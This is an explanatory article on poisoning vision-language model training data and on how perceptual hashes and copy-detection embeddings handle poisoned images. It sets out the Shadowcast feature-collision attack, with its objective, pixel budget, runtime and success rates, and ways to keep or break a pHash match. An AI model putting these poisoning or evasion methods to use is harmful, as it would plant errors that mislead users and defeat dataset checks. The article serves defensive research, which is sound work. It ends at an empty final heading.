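# Perceptual hashing and near-duplicate detection against poisoned training images

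## Poisoned training images and two kinds of hash

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Poisoned images can look entirely ordinary. Many of the automatic tools that people use to find copies in image datasets rely on perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay the same, or nearly so, as long as an image looks the same. Engineers design these codes to ignore small pixel changes. Such changes are often the only difference between a poisoned image and an ordinary one, so these tools tend to treat the two as the same picture.

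### Where the images and their copies come from

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. It learns from images paired with related text. The cheapest source of these pairs is the web, where page authors attach a short description, called alt text, to many of their pictures. LAION-5B, an open collection of such pairs, holds 5.85 billion of them, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Its builders kept a pair only if CLIP, a neural network that rates how well a text fits a picture, gave it a high enough score.

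Nobody can check billions of pictures by hand, and the people who posted them are strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, contrasted this with ordinary computer security, which tries to keep outsiders away from a system, whereas dataset builders accept data from them. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many collections publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides which picture arrives. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain 400 million and 700 million image-caption pairs. They also searched for signs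 that someone had already done this and found none.

The same collection method also brings in millions of copies. One picture can appear on many sites at different sizes and compression levels, and one web address can appear thousands of times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) traces 27,162 entries of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to a single all-white image on a website for computer drivers. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimate that the collection contains roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the total. They compared compressed CLIP features and estimated that 91% of the matches were real, so the figure is a good estimate but not an exact count.

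Merging several sources adds further overlap. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.9 billion raw pairs, most of them from two collections that both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team left out a third collection because it overlapped heavily with those two. After filtering for size and visual quality, they used matching addresses and a perceptual hash to remove about 19.7 million repeats within individual sources and another 1.94 million between sources. A neural network trained to recognise edited copies then found 5.22 million more. The final dataset has 103.8 million pairs.

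Dataset builders use hashing for two jobs. The first is to remove repeats, which waste computing time, skew the data towards whatever people repost most, and make a model more likely to memorise images. When Webster and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the captions of some of the most duplicated pictures in LAION-2B, it reproduced several of the pictures almost exactly. The second job is to check each image against a list, either of pictures that must not enter the dataset or of pictures that someone has already approved. Checks against lists of unwanted images come from content moderation, where platforms and investigators have long used them to find abuse material, extremist media and copyright violations.

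### Making a poisoned image

The running example comes from *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early attack on vision-language models. One of the researchers' aims was to make a model mistake the check-engine light on a car's dashboard for the low-fuel light. A driver who photographed the lit engine symbol and asked the model what it meant would be told that the car needs petrol.

The crude way to teach this mistake is to caption photos of check-engine lights "low fuel light", but anyone who compares the picture with the caption will notice. Xu and colleagues instead began with a photo of a low-fuel light, the clean original $x_d$. They gave it a truthful caption by having one language model describe the photo and another reword the description to mention the low-fuel light. Then they changed the pixels very slightly, so that a person still sees a low-fuel light while the model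 receives something close to a check-engine light.

This is possible because a vision-language model does not work on pixels directly. A vision encoder, written $F$, first turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the rest of the model reads those. The attacker picks a photo of a check-engine light, $x_o$, and searches for a poisoned image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

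The left half minimizes the distance between the poisoned image's features and those of the check-engine photo. The right half keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the clean original. This limit is the perturbation budget, which Xu and colleagues set at 8/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. That is a shift of only about 3% of the scale, but the attacker may shift every value in the picture, and a photo of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 of them. Many tiny changes, all chosen to move the features in the same direction, can add up to a large shift.

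The search is routine. At each step, a program computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the features closer to the target, moves every value by 0.2/255 in that direction, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 such steps, halving the step size for the second thousand. This took an average of 86 seconds per image on one graphics card, so fifty poisoned photos take a little over an hour. The idea predates 2024. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trick, called feature collision, in a 2018 attack on image classifiers. That attack penalised large pixel changes instead of capping them.

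In the common form of fine-tuning that Xu and colleagues studied, the vision encoder stays frozen, so training doesn't change the features the attacker gave the poisoned photo. The language part of the model receives features typical of a check-engine light together with a text about low fuel, and it learns to connect them. When a user later submits an unaltered photo of a check-engine light, its features are close to those of the poisoned photo, so the model gives an answer about fuel.

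For their main tests, Xu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions, plus between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. They then showed it 200 new photos of check-engine lights and asked, "What does this warning light mean?" They counted the attack as successful if the answer named the low-fuel light and did not mention the check-engine light. With 30 poisoned pairs, under 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. Above 50 pairs, or 1.4%, the rate passed 80%. In a parallel task, where the model learned to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, the rate passed 95% with the same number of poisoned pairs. Scores on two standard tests of visual question answering hardly changed, so a routine quality check would not have detected the attack.

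Those results depend on two conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker had a copy of the victim's vision encoder, which is realistic for open models. Poisons made with a different model's encoder still worked on LLaVA-1.5 in most cases, though less well. The training set was also small. If a larger set needs the same 1.4% share of poisoned pairs, a collection of two billion would need 28 million poisoned images. But the number needed may not grow in proportion to the collection. Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures replaced, 0.00025% of the total, and changed how it classified a chosen image in 60% of their trials. Misclassifying one particular image is an easier goal than misreading every photo of a warning light, so the number of poisons needed for the warning-light attack at web scale is still unknown.

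A clean-label poison is a poisoned image whose text correctly describes what a person sees in it, like the low-fuel photo. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) define the term more narrowly in *CBV*. They exclude Shadowcast because its attacker writes new captions and cannot poison an existing pair by changing only the image. They also say that Shadowcast images show visible specks, especially in plain backgrounds. But their comparison used a perturbation setting of 0.1. If that is a fraction of the full pixel range, it is about three times the 8/255 budget of Xu and colleagues, so the comparison is weak evidence about what people notice at 8/255.

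Attacks published in 2026 go further. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) kept the 8/255 per-pixel limit but poisoned preference data, in which each image comes with a better and a worse answer. With every annotation correct and 2% of the data poisoned, the attack got a small model to call red traffic lights green in 98% of tests. Guo and colleagues planted backdoors, which are errors that appear only when an image contains a hidden signal, without changing any captions. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, but they let an image generator repaint part of each picture with no per-pixel limit.

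### One photo, two codes

Suppose someone saves the clean low-fuel photo again as a JPEG at a lower quality setting. JPEG compression throws away fine detail that people hardly notice, so the picture looks the same, but nearly every byte of the file is different.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code, 256 bits in this case, that changes completely when any bit of the file changes. The re-saved photo's code is therefore as different from the original's as an unrelated photo's would be. Comparing two codes shows, for all practical purposes, whether the files are identical, but not whether they differ by one pixel or the whole picture.

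A perceptual hash is computed from the visible picture, usually from its coarse pattern of light and dark. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured how re-saving photos changes several such hashes. They re-saved 250,000 Flickr photos at a low JPEG quality of 30 and compared the hashes before and after. With pHash, a widely used 64-bit perceptual hash, 83.9% of the photos kept exactly the same hash. The average Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two hashes differ) between a photo and its re-saved copy was about a third of a bit. Two unrelated photos differed on average in about 31 of the 64 bits, close to the 32 expected by chance. However, the largest distance between a photo and its re-saved copy was 30 bits, so pHash failed to match at least one picture to its copy.

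A cryptographic hash rejects harmless changes to an image along with malicious ones. Carlini and colleagues had the images of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, as downloaded in 2018, and they downloaded them again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million had the same SHA-256 hash. A dataset builder who required exact matches would lose the other 1.8 million. Some of these changes are harmless. When Carlini and colleagues used exact matching to look for hijacked domains, they found that two of the suspected domains still had the same owners, who had only re-encoded their images. A perceptual hash would accept such images, but Carlini and colleagues rejected it as a defence because an attacker can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash.

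In the warning light example, SHA-256 gives both the poisoned photo and the harmlessly re-saved photo codes that differ from the clean original's. Neither kind of hash measures how the vision encoder represents the two photos, which is what distinguishes the poisoned one from the re-saved one.

### Matches, lists and errors

A tool that uses perceptual hashes needs a match threshold, the distance between hashes within which it declares two images copies. A near-duplicate is an image that matches another without being the same file. Builders often add a copy-detection embedding, a longer list of numbers from a neural network trained to place edited copies of an image close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *VL-Dedup* that perceptual hashes find near-identical copies, while these embeddings also find copies after crops, rotations and colour changes.

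Deduplication means finding groups of matching images in a dataset and removing some or all of each group. In a set of image-text pairs, deleting an image usually deletes its caption too. A blocklist is a list of hashes used to remove matching images, and an allowlist is a list of hashes used to accept matching images as known and good. Several LAION collections now include SHA-256 hashes, which can serve as an allowlist.

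A collision is a match between two images that look different. It is accidental if nobody altered either image, and constructed if someone altered one of them to produce the match. Evasion means altering an image so that it no longer matches unaltered copies. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) calls evasion "detection avoidance" and a constructed collision a "targeted second pre-image". It also uses "poisoning" to mean flooding a detector with false matches, which does not involve training a model.

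The perceptual hash works as designed when it matches the poisoned low-fuel photo to its clean original, because the two pictures look alike. The match is not a collision, and the attacker has not evaded the hash.

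## How a perceptual hash is computed and compared

pHash, the 64-bit hash that McKeown and Buchanan tested on re-saved Flickr photos, is simple enough to follow from the pixels to the final bits. Several of its steps recur in other designs, including some that use neural networks.

### pHash step by step

The version of pHash that Aubin and colleagues used for MONET first converts the picture to greyscale, so each pixel has a single brightness value. It then shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels, whatever its original size and shape. A 12-megapixel photo of a low-fuel light becomes 1,024 brightness values, each standing for about 12,000 of the original pixels.

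The next step is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as amounts of 1,024 fixed wave patterns. One pattern is flat grey. Another fades once from bright on the left to dark on the right, and another fades from top to bottom. The rest alternate between bright and dark more and more often, in one direction or in both. Adding up all the patterns in the right amounts gives back the small picture exactly. The amount of each pattern, its coefficient, is

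$$C(u,v)=\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{2N}.$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $x$ and column $y$, and $N$ is 32. $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-waves that fit down and across the picture. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{1/N}$ for zero half-waves and $\sqrt{2/N}$ otherwise.

Coefficients with low $u$ and $v$ describe the broad layout of light and dark, and those with high $u$ and $v$ describe fine detail. The program keeps only 64 of the 1,024 coefficients, those with $u$ and $v$ both from 0 to 7. It finds the median of the 64, writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others, and joins the bits in a fixed order.

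These steps explain why some edits do not change the hash. Brightening the picture uniformly changes only $C(0,0)$, the flat pattern, which is normally so far above the median that its bit stays the same. Raising the contrast multiplies the other coefficients by a common factor, so their order stays the same. Both statements fail if many pixels reach pure black or pure white. JPEG compression applies the same transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and saves space mainly by rounding off the high frequencies. In a large photo, those blocks are so small that shrinking the picture removes most of the damage.

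### A worked example

Take a picture that is only 4 by 4 pixels after shrinking, and keep just the 2 by 2 block of lowest frequencies, so that the hash has four bits. The picture shows a bright symbol on the left of a dark dashboard:

$$f=\begin{pmatrix}20&20&20&20\\180&120&40&20\\220&160&60&20\\60&40&20&20\end{pmatrix}$$

With $N=4$, the flat pattern gives every row or column a weight of 0.5. The pattern with one half-wave has the weights 0.653, 0.271, −0.271 and −0.653. $C(0,0)$ is therefore a quarter of the sum of all pixels, or 260. For $C(0,1)$, the fade from left to right, add up each column (480, 340, 140 and 80) and apply the weights:

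$$C(0,1)=0.5\,(0.653\cdot480+0.271\cdot340-0.271\cdot140-0.653\cdot80)=157.7.$$

The same method gives $C(1,0)=-33.1$ and $C(1,1)=-29.1$. The median of the four coefficients is 64.3, halfway between 157.7 and −29.1. The first two coefficients are above the median and the last two are below it, so the hash is 1100.

Now suppose that someone re-saves the picture and the compression moves pixel values by up to 4 levels:

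$$f'=\begin{pmatrix}22&19&21&18\\176&124&38&22\\223&157&62&19\\58&42&19&21\end{pmatrix}$$

Almost every pixel has changed, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The coefficients are now 260.3, 157.7, −33.3 and −28.0. The hash is still 1100, so the Hamming distance between the two pictures' hashes is 0.

Mirroring the original picture has a much larger effect. The left-to-right fade reverses, so $C(0,1)$ becomes −157.7 and $C(1,1)$ becomes 29.1. The median drops to −2.0 and the hash becomes 1001. It differs from 1100 in the second and fourth positions, a Hamming distance of 2.

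In the full 64-bit hash, mirroring reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd $v$, which is half of them. The median usually lies near zero, so most of those 32 bits flip. The mirrored photo's hash is then about as far from the original's as an unrelated photo's hash is.

### PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Meta released PDQ in 2019 for finding abusive pictures on social networks. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) notes that it closely resembles pHash. PDQ shrinks the grey picture to 64 by 64 pixels instead of 32 by 32 and keeps the 16 by 16 lowest frequencies. It compares these with their median, as pHash does, which gives 256 bits. The longer hash describes the layout in more detail, but a mirrored picture still gets a very different hash. One remedy is to hash all eight versions of a picture that flips and quarter turns can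 produce, and compare each hash with the stored one.

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and many online platforms use it to find known abuse images. It uses conventional image processing rather than a neural network, but Microsoft has never published the algorithm. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked code as a black box, which let them hash any picture without knowing the algorithm's steps.

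A PhotoDNA code has 1,152 bits, which hold 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Counting differing bits would make little sense here, because the numbers 127 and 128 are neighbours but differ in all eight bits. Researchers instead measure the distance between two codes $x$ and $y$ from the numbers themselves:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or match threshold it uses. Earlier researchers recommended a threshold between 150 and 175 on this scale. Two codes are 150 apart if, for example, each of the 144 numbers differs by 12.5.

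Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check photos on users' devices against a list of known abuse images. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism, and researchers soon produced different-looking pictures with the same hash. The hash function is still on Apple devices.

NeuralHash first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, in colour. It then uses a neural network instead of the cosine transform. The network turns the picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Apple trained the network so that the arrows for similar-looking pictures point in nearly the same direction. The program multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get 96 new numbers and keeps only their signs, one bit each.

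Geometrically, each bit records which side of a plane the arrow lies on. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction are on the same side of most planes, so their codes agree in most positions. If the planes have random directions, the expected share of differing bits is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 10 degrees would change about 5 of the 96 bits.

### SSCD, a copy-detection embedding

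Reducing a network's output to 96 bits saves space but loses information. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) keeps the full list of numbers. "Self-supervised" means that nobody has to label the training pictures. The training program edits each picture in several ways, such as cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours, and adjusts the network so that edited versions of the same picture get similar lists and other pictures get different ones.

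Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, also mention entropy regularisation, a term in the training objective that pushes each picture's list away from its nearest neighbours. Spreading out the lists of unrelated pictures makes it easier to use one match threshold for a whole collection.

CLIP and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network from Meta, were built for a different purpose. They give similar lists of numbers to pictures with similar content, so two different photos of low-fuel lights may get similar lists. A dataset builder looking for copies wants to keep both photos.

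The version of SSCD that Aubin and colleagues used outputs 512 numbers. They compared two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The team declared a match at 0.75 or above, an angle of at most 41 degrees. They report that SSCD's developers recommend this value because it gave 90% precision on DISC, a public test set for copy detection. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, so one match in ten was wrong.

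The figure may not hold for another collection, because precision also depends on how many true copies the collection contains. Aubin and colleagues therefore checked their own data by inspecting random pairs at different levels of similarity. Above a similarity of 0.75, they consistently found near-duplicates. Below it, they found related but distinct pictures, such as different frames from one series.

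Some pictures made from a template were exceptions. Two bar charts with unrelated titles and data had an SSCD similarity of 0.92, because SSCD responds only weakly to text inside a picture. Their pHash distance was 20 bits, so pHash would not have matched them. Two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words were close under both measures, with an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and a pHash distance of 4 bits. Two photos of the same dashboard with different warning lights lit could also be mistaken for duplicates, since most of the picture is identical.

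### What a match threshold trades off

Loosening the threshold catches more real copies but also produces more false matches between different pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured both errors for PhotoDNA on 202,599 photos of celebrities, including at least 4,629 that they had identified as matching another photo in the set. With the threshold at a distance of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of these and produced one false match. At 175, it missed 17.8% and produced 32 false matches. The miss rates probably overstate how often PhotoDNA fails on real copies, because they also counted photos of a person in nearly the same pose as pairs that should match.

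Aubin and colleagues examined groups of pictures that pHash matched at several distances. At a distance of 2 bits, the groups they show contain copies that look identical and differ only in compression or other minor pixel changes. At 4 bits, they also contain copies with slightly different resolution or colour. But some unrelated pictures were only 1 bit apart, mostly simple compositions such as a small object on a plain background or a product centred on white. In such pictures, the 64 lowest frequencies describe little more than a blob in the middle. No pHash threshold removes all of these errors without also losing real copies.

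Collection size matters as much as the threshold. A set of 100 million images contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. If the hash bits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, a pHash threshold of 4 would produce about 180 false pairs, and a threshold of 10 would produce about 50 million. Real pictures produce more false pairs than this because so many of them share a layout.

Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate the expected number of false matches when checking one picture against a collection as $Np$, where $N$ is the number of images in the collection and $p$ is the probability that an unrelated pair matches. They set their thresholds so that $p$ was one in ten million. With the 98,985 images in their test, that gives about one false match per hundred unrelated pictures checked. With 100 million images, the same thresholds would give ten false matches per picture.

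Developers choose thresholds to suit the task. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, wanted reliable matches among 565,000 three-dimensional medical scans and accepted that they would miss some. Their hash shrinks each scan to a cube of 16 by 16 by 16 points and, without applying a cosine transform, compares each point with the median to produce 4,096 bits. They counted two scans as a match if their hashes differed by 100 bits or fewer.

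The team then checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each consisting of a scan and its closest candidate. Of the 1,000 pairs below the threshold, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 above it, 974 were duplicates that the threshold had missed. Many of the missed pairs were different reconstructions of one scan, or scans from the same session at different stages of a contrast injection, so they were not strictly copies.

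### Comparing 100 million images

Computing the codes takes less processing than comparing them. Kazempourradi and colleagues timed pHash at 5.2 milliseconds per image and PDQ at 31 milliseconds, each on one processor core, and SSCD at 2.7 milliseconds on a graphics card. At those speeds, 100 million images would take about 140 core-hours for pHash, 860 core-hours for PDQ and 75 hours on one graphics card for SSCD. The pHash codes would fill 0.8 gigabytes, and the SSCD lists, at 4 bytes per number, would fill about 205 gigabytes.

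Comparing every pair is practical for smaller collections. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) compared 40,000 test documents with 320,000 training documents by multiplying two matrices of CLIP features, which produced all 12.8 billion cosine similarities at once. Comparing 100 million images with each other would take about 400,000 times as many comparisons.

A program can find identical pHash codes by sorting them, which puts equal codes next to each other and avoids comparing every pair. To find near matches, it cuts each 64-bit code into five pieces. If two codes differ in at most four positions, at least one piece must be identical in both, because four differences can affect at most four pieces. The program looks up codes that share a piece and computes the full Hamming distance only for those.

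Searching lists of numbers such as SSCD's requires a nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds the stored lists closest to a given one. One common type sorts the lists into clusters beforehand and searches only the few clusters nearest the query. Another type, which Kirchhoff and colleagues used through a program called Annoy, builds many trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the collection in two, and a search follows only the most promising branches. Both methods are approximate and can occasionally miss the true nearest neighbour.

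Many indexes measure straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity, but once every vector is scaled to length 1, either measure ranks matches identically. This is because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$, so a cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 0.71. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues rely on this equivalence in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), in searches of up to 15 million images.

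Aubin and colleagues used the open library FAISS to fetch the 64 nearest neighbours of each image. For 100 million images, this gives 6.4 billion candidate pairs, about one in 800,000 of all possible pairs. They chose 64 because it was large enough for the biggest group of near-duplicates they saw. They then merged matching pairs into groups, so two images that do not match each other can land in the same group if both match a third. Deduplication took only 2 to 3% of the 175,000 GPU hours spent on the dataset, and writing new captions took most of the rest.

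### Which edits break a match

Hashes like pHash usually survive compression and resizing, but changes of geometry quickly defeat them. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of a medical imaging challenge, includes a small test on 50 frames from a swallowable camera. A pair counted as a match only if two different 64-bit hashes were both within 6 bits. Every frame matched after resizing and after JPEG compression, even at quality 50. After rotation, 40 of the 50 frames matched at 2 degrees, 5 at 5 degrees, and none at 10 degrees. No frame matched after any of the centre crops.

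This test is stricter than a check with pHash alone because it requires two hashes to agree, but the pattern follows from how such hashes work. If someone crops the edges off the low-fuel photo, the program stretches what remains to fill the same 32 by 32 grid. Every bright and dark area moves and grows, so the amounts of most wave patterns change. A rotation also moves everything except the centre. Uniform changes in brightness don't matter, but colour shifts can, because turning a red symbol blue may change its grey value while the dashboard around it stays the same.

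Larson and Leach argue that scanner noise and slight distortion often give two scans of the same page different perceptual hashes, though they did not measure how often. Instead of hashing, they used CLIP to propose candidate pairs, then compared the recognised text and matched small visual details between the two pages.

Neural networks can learn to tolerate such edits, but some do so better than others. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compares NeuralHash with DinoHash, a 96-bit hash built on DINOv2, using a million AI-generated pictures. The two hashes tolerated changes in brightness and contrast about equally well, but DinoHash did markedly better on the other edits. DinoHash's own developers ran the comparison, and they could not explain the gap because Apple has not published how it trained NeuralHash.

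*Double Down on Defense* (2026) covers a wider range of neural hashes, including SSCD, and seven ordinary edits. At the mildest setting of each edit, the unmodified hashes still matched nearly always. The researchers also tested a defence that makes deliberate evasion harder, but it removed much of SSCD's tolerance for crops and rotations. Protecting a hash against an attacker can therefore reduce the robustness it needs to find ordinary copies.

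In MONET, SSCD also found copies with flips, added watermarks or changed backgrounds that pHash had missed. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this kind of tolerance by applying 35 edits to 2,000 product photos and searching for the originals among 98,985 images. They set the threshold at one false match per ten million unrelated pairs. The best of the networks trained for copy detection, which include SSCD, found the right original for 75.5% of the edited pictures. DINOv2, which was not trained specifically for copy detection, found it for 65.0%.

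Many of the 35 edits were severe, which helps explain why the miss rate of one in four is high next to the results for JPEG compression. One crop kept 30% of each side, or 9% of the picture's area. Another edit shrank the photo to half size and pasted it onto a different photo.

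## Why a poisoned image matches its clean original

Crops and rotations break a pHash match because they move whole areas of light and dark, which poisoning leaves in place. The attack by Xu and colleagues changes each pixel value of the low-fuel photo by at most 8 levels out of 255, and most of that change cancels out when the hashing program shrinks the picture. A short calculation shows how much remains, and how a different change of the same size could alter the hash considerably.

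### Random changes average out

Take a grey photo of 336 by 336 pixels and raise or lower every pixel by exactly 8 levels, tossing a coin for each. pHash shrinks the photo to a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell covers 10.5 by 10.5 pixels, about 110 in total, and its value is the average of theirs. About as many of those pixels went up as went down, so the changes nearly cancel. The average of $n$ independent changes of 8 levels has a typical size (standard deviation) of $8/\sqrt n$, so each cell changes by about

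$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{110}}\approx 0.76\ \text{grey levels.}$$

The cosine transform does not enlarge these changes. The squares of the 1,024 weights in each wave pattern add up to 1, so independent changes of 0.76 in the cells shift each coefficient by about 0.76. The coefficients of a real photo are much larger. For example, a broad wave that goes 10 levels above and below the average brightness has a coefficient of about 160 if it runs both across and down the picture, and about 226 if it runs in only one direction.

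A bit flips only when its coefficient crosses the median. Half of the 64 coefficients always lie above the median, so bits flip in pairs, when a coefficient just below the median overtakes one just above it. The random change makes two such coefficients swap about 18% of the time if they are 1 unit apart, and about 0.3% of the time if they are 3 units apart. In an ordinary photo, the coefficients are spread over hundreds of units, so the hash will probably stay the same or change by 2 bits. Either result is within a match threshold of 4 bits.

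The calculation assumes that shrinking averages all the pixels in a cell. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) describes a version of pHash that comes close to this by averaging neighbouring pixels to blur the picture before resizing it. A program that picked one pixel per cell would pass on the full 8 levels, and each coefficient would shift by about 8.

For the same reason, the shift is smaller in larger photos. For a square photo with sides of $s$ pixels, the typical shift is $8\times 32/s$. A 12-megapixel photo has so many pixels per cell that the shift falls to about 0.07. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) poisoned two standard collections of 32-by-32-pixel images within the same 8/255 budget. Those images are already the size of the pHash grid, so averaging does not reduce the shift.

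The other assumption, that the signs are independent, is less safe. An attacker's program chooses the direction for each pixel from the vision encoder's response, and neighbouring pixels may well move together. If they move together in 4 by 4 blocks, the shift in each low-frequency coefficient grows fourfold, to about 3, and in 14 by 14 blocks it grows to about 11. That is still small next to 160, but it could flip several bits in a plain picture with many coefficients near the median.

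The shift is smaller in real poisons for two other reasons. The calculation moves every pixel by the full 8 levels the budget allows, but real poisons move some pixels less. In a colour photo, the attacker also changes red, green and blue separately. If the signs of those changes are also independent, converting to greyscale cuts the change from 8 levels to about 5.3, and the shift in each coefficient to about 0.5.

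In a photo of a lit symbol on a black dashboard, random changes to the black pixels do not cancel within a cell, because pure black cannot get darker. Instead, they brighten the black areas by about 4 levels on average. This mainly reduces the contrast between the dashboard and the symbol, which leaves the order of the coefficients, and therefore the hash, largely unchanged.

### Changes that line up with a pattern

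Suppose that the attacker instead picks one of the 64 wave patterns, raises every pixel by 8 levels where the pattern is bright, and lowers every pixel by 8 levels where it is dark. Whole cells now move in the same direction, and every cell pushes the coefficient the same way. For a pattern with waves both across and down, the coefficient changes by

$$8\cdot\frac{2}{32}\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31}\left|\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{64}\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{64}\right|\approx 207.$$

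This is about 270 times the shift from random signs, although no pixel changes more than before. The altered photo would have faint, broad bands with sharp edges. A smoother version, strongest at the peaks of the wave and fading between them, would be harder to see and would still move the coefficient by 128.

Moving one coefficient past the median flips only two bits, so the photo would still match at a threshold of 4. An attacker could break the match by pushing three coefficients up past the median, which forces three others below it and flips six bits. The sum of the squared shifts is roughly fixed, so each coefficient can move less than one could alone, but still by about 120 units. Many photos have three coefficients within that distance below the median.

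Experiments confirm that people can defeat these hashes deliberately. Jain and colleagues attacked pHash, PDQ and two simpler hashes. According to McKeown and Buchanan's summary of that work, a threshold loose enough to catch the altered images would have produced unacceptably many false matches. The attacker doesn't need the program's code. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of plans to scan photos on users' phones, notes that the attack works even against a scanner on a remote server that limits the number of queries.

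An attacker can also keep the hash unchanged. A greyscale photo of 336 by 336 pixels has 112,896 values, and pHash depends on only 64 combinations of them. After each step of the search for a poisoned image, the attacker's program could remove the part of the change that affects those 64 combinations. That would leave 112,832 independent ways to alter the photo, so the restriction should barely weaken the attack.

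Most published poisons do neither of these things. Xu and colleagues' objective includes the vision encoder and the pixel limit, but no hash. The poisoned low-fuel photo should match its clean original under pHash because nothing in the search favors an image with a different hash.

### PDQ, neural hashes and a missing measurement

The same reasoning applies to PDQ. Each cell in its 64 by 64 grid averages only about 28 pixels, and PDQ keeps finer patterns, whose coefficients tend to be smaller. More bits will therefore flip, but PDQ can also tolerate more flips. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Meta's hashes, PDQ's developers regard a distance of 30 or less out of 256 as a confident match. The re-saved JPEGs that McKeown and Buchanan tested differed from their originals by an average of 2.4 bits, although only 23% kept the same PDQ hash.

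The averaging argument fails for NeuralHash and SSCD. NeuralHash enlarges a 336-pixel photo to 360 pixels, so the poison reaches its neural network at nearly full strength. The reason to expect a match is instead that the developers trained these networks to give similar results for edited copies. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, re-saving a photo at low JPEG quality changed an average of 0.8 of NeuralHash's 96 bits. Poisoning may change more bits than JPEG compression does, because poisoners choose their changes to mislead a neural network.

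Whether a poison made for a vision encoder also misleads a copy-detection network depends on how well such attacks transfer between networks. The evidence on hashes is mixed. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes attacks on perceptual hashes as highly transferable, but McKeown and Buchanan cite a study in which attacks did not transfer well between conventional and neural hashes. Both statements concern images altered to fool a hash, so they are only indirect evidence about poisons.

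No published study appears to have measured how often poisoned images match their clean originals under pHash, PDQ or SSCD. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025), which is among the closest work, describes an attack on image-search systems that learn their own hash codes. It shows poisoned photos next to their originals with barely visible differences, but looking similar to people doesn't establish how often the images would match under these methods.

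*ME* (2025) reports SSCD similarities for an attack that trains an image generator to reproduce a copyrighted picture, using poisoned images based on that picture. The average similarity between the poisoned images and the copyrighted pictures stayed below 0.5, far short of the 0.75 that Aubin and colleagues counted as a match. This suggests that some kinds of poisoned image would not match their originals. But these images differ from their sources by much more than a few levels per pixel, so we can't use this result to predict whether the low-fuel photo would match.

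The missing experiment would be easy to run because Xu and colleagues have published their code. Anyone could generate a few hundred poisoned photos, hash them along with their originals, and count the matches. Until someone does, the calculation supports a confident prediction of a match for pHash, a slightly less confident one for PDQ, and only a reasonable guess for SSCD.

### What a match says about poisoning

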